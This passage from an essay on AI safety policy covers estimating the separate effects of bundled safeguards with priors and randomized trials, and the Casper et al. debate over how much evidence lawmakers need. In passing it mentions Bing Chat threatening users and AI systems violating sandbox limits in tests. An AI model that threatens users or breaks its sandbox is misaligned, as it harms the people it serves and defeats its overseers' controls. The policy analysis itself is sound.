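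The best source of a prior is an experiment. Suppose the company had tested the filter alone on a random half of accounts and found an effect of −0.4, with a standard error of 0.1. Using this result as the prior for the filter, and keeping the wide prior for the check, changes the estimate for the check from −0.25 ± 0.36 to −0.09 ± 0.14, so testing one measure also makes the estimate for the other much more precise. This works only if the filter has the same percentage effect when the check is also in force. If the experiment was run in a test environment, the prior needs to be wider, because results there may not carry over to real use.

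Evidence from other industries can suggest how large effects usually are, but effect sizes depend on the kind of measure. A prior borrowed from the firearm study would make it very unlikely that any one measure cuts incidents by more than 20%. That may be reasonable for a reporting law, but it would be far too narrow for a technical safeguard such as Anthropic's rules about sandbox limits, which cut violations by 68% to 96% in tests.

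Expert surveys can cover measures that nobody has tested, but experts can expect benefits that don't appear, as with the text messages and incentives in the Bangladesh mask trial. This is a good reason to ask mainly about the size of effects, as the firearm researchers did. Researchers surveying experts about overlapping safeguards would also have to specify whether they are asking about a measure's effect alone or its effect when added to the others, since the two can differ by a factor of two or more.

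The larger problem is that the experts may have interests that bias their answers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research showing that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. Such people might underrate rules that cost the companies money. Auditors and safety researchers, in turn, could overrate the measures they provide. Publishing each expert's answers and affiliations, and running the analysis separately with each group's priors, would show whether these interests change the result.

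### The dispute over acting first

Lawmakers often have to decide before anyone has estimated the separate effects, and people disagree about how much evidence they should demand. Casper and colleagues argue against setting the standard too high, partly because the available evidence is skewed, so a high standard leads lawmakers to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. Companies disclose selectively. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure, such as the subtle biases that remain after developers train a model not to make openly prejudiced statements. A good record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

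Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. They print old calls of this kind next to a recent one about AI to show how alike the statements sound. This history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show that any particular call is wrong.

Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information.

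They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the United States had fully met only one, by having a government AI safety institute. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois have since introduced several of the other measures for large developers.

They answer the objection that 15 requirements are too burdensome by saying that leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. They answer the objection that process rules lead to stricter ones by saying that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. The second answer is convincing. The first is convincing for the largest companies, but less so for a small developer that has promised nothing.

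Process rules are also meant to change how companies behave, not only to collect data. Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors because this would push companies to be more careful. If it did, the new records would begin just as behaviour changed, with no earlier records for comparison. The rules can therefore produce evidence about AI in general but little about their own effects.

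The other side includes Gavin Newsom, California's governor, who vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, and called for regulation based on empirical evidence. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), an article by 17 researchers, argues that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The article later acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Such ties affect how far to trust the researchers, but their argument should be judged on its merits.

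The case for requiring evidence is strong. A package that works can contain a measure that does harm, like the earlier pair with effects of +0.3 and −0.8. Dropping the harmful measure would cut the remaining incidents by a further 26%, but nobody could tell this from the total alone. Ineffective measures also take staff and money from effective ones. They are hard to remove later, because nobody can show that they are useless and no official wants to be blamed for the next incident. Adopting a measure everywhere at once also removes the comparison that could have shown whether the measure works, as happened when nearly every American state passed a law on sexual deepfakes. And if lawmakers don't insist on data, they rely on priors, often those of whoever lobbied hardest.

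The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. The article's high standard applies to highly committal policies, and the article also supports incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gives regulators no particular role in these. The two sides disagree mainly about substantive rules, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would cost companies a lot and whose benefit nobody has measured.

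It is reasonable to ask for evidence that a package of safety measures is likely to help as a whole, and for a plan to find out later which parts are needed. Requiring proof that every part works is less reasonable, because measures introduced together can't meet that standard, however effective they are.

### Adopting a package and varying its parts

Public health offers some support for this middle course. *Firearm injury*, an article on preventing gun injuries, suggests that lawmakers may have to accept uncertainty about single gun laws and adopt packages, as they successfully did against tobacco. But the evidence on how tobacco policies interact is still poor because nobody planned for the second step.

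The second step is to vary the parts on purpose. If the risk is acceptable, the company in the worked example could keep the filter for everyone and remove the agent check for a random half of accounts. Suppose the check's estimated effect in this trial is −0.1, with a standard error of 0.05. A standard error that small requires about 800 incidents in each half. The table shows how much the check appears to cut incidents under the three pairs of priors.

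| Priors | Before the trial | After the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 22% | 10% |
| Wide for the check, narrow for the filter | 37% | 13% |
| Narrow for the check, wide for the filter | 2% | 8% |

Before the trial, people with different priors could reasonably disagree about whether to keep the check, because removing it would raise incidents by an expected 2% under one prior and 59% under another. The trial results bring them close to agreement.

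If a measure takes few resources and is unlikely to do harm, a company can keep it without testing it and save its experiments for measures burdensome enough that knowing their effects matters. Where removing a safeguard would be too dangerous, the company can vary its strictness instead, for example by randomly assigning each new model to wait 14 or 30 days before it goes into use for research. With only a few models a year, this experiment would take a long time to produce a clear result.

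Governments could also write variation into a law. Illinois could have drawn lots to decide which large developers have their first audit in 2028 and which in 2029. The result would still have been imprecise because there are so few large developers, and those with later audits might have prepared early. Safeguards that a company can switch on for individual accounts are much better suited to random assignment, so a regulator may learn more by requiring companies to run and publish trials of them than by staggering its own rules.
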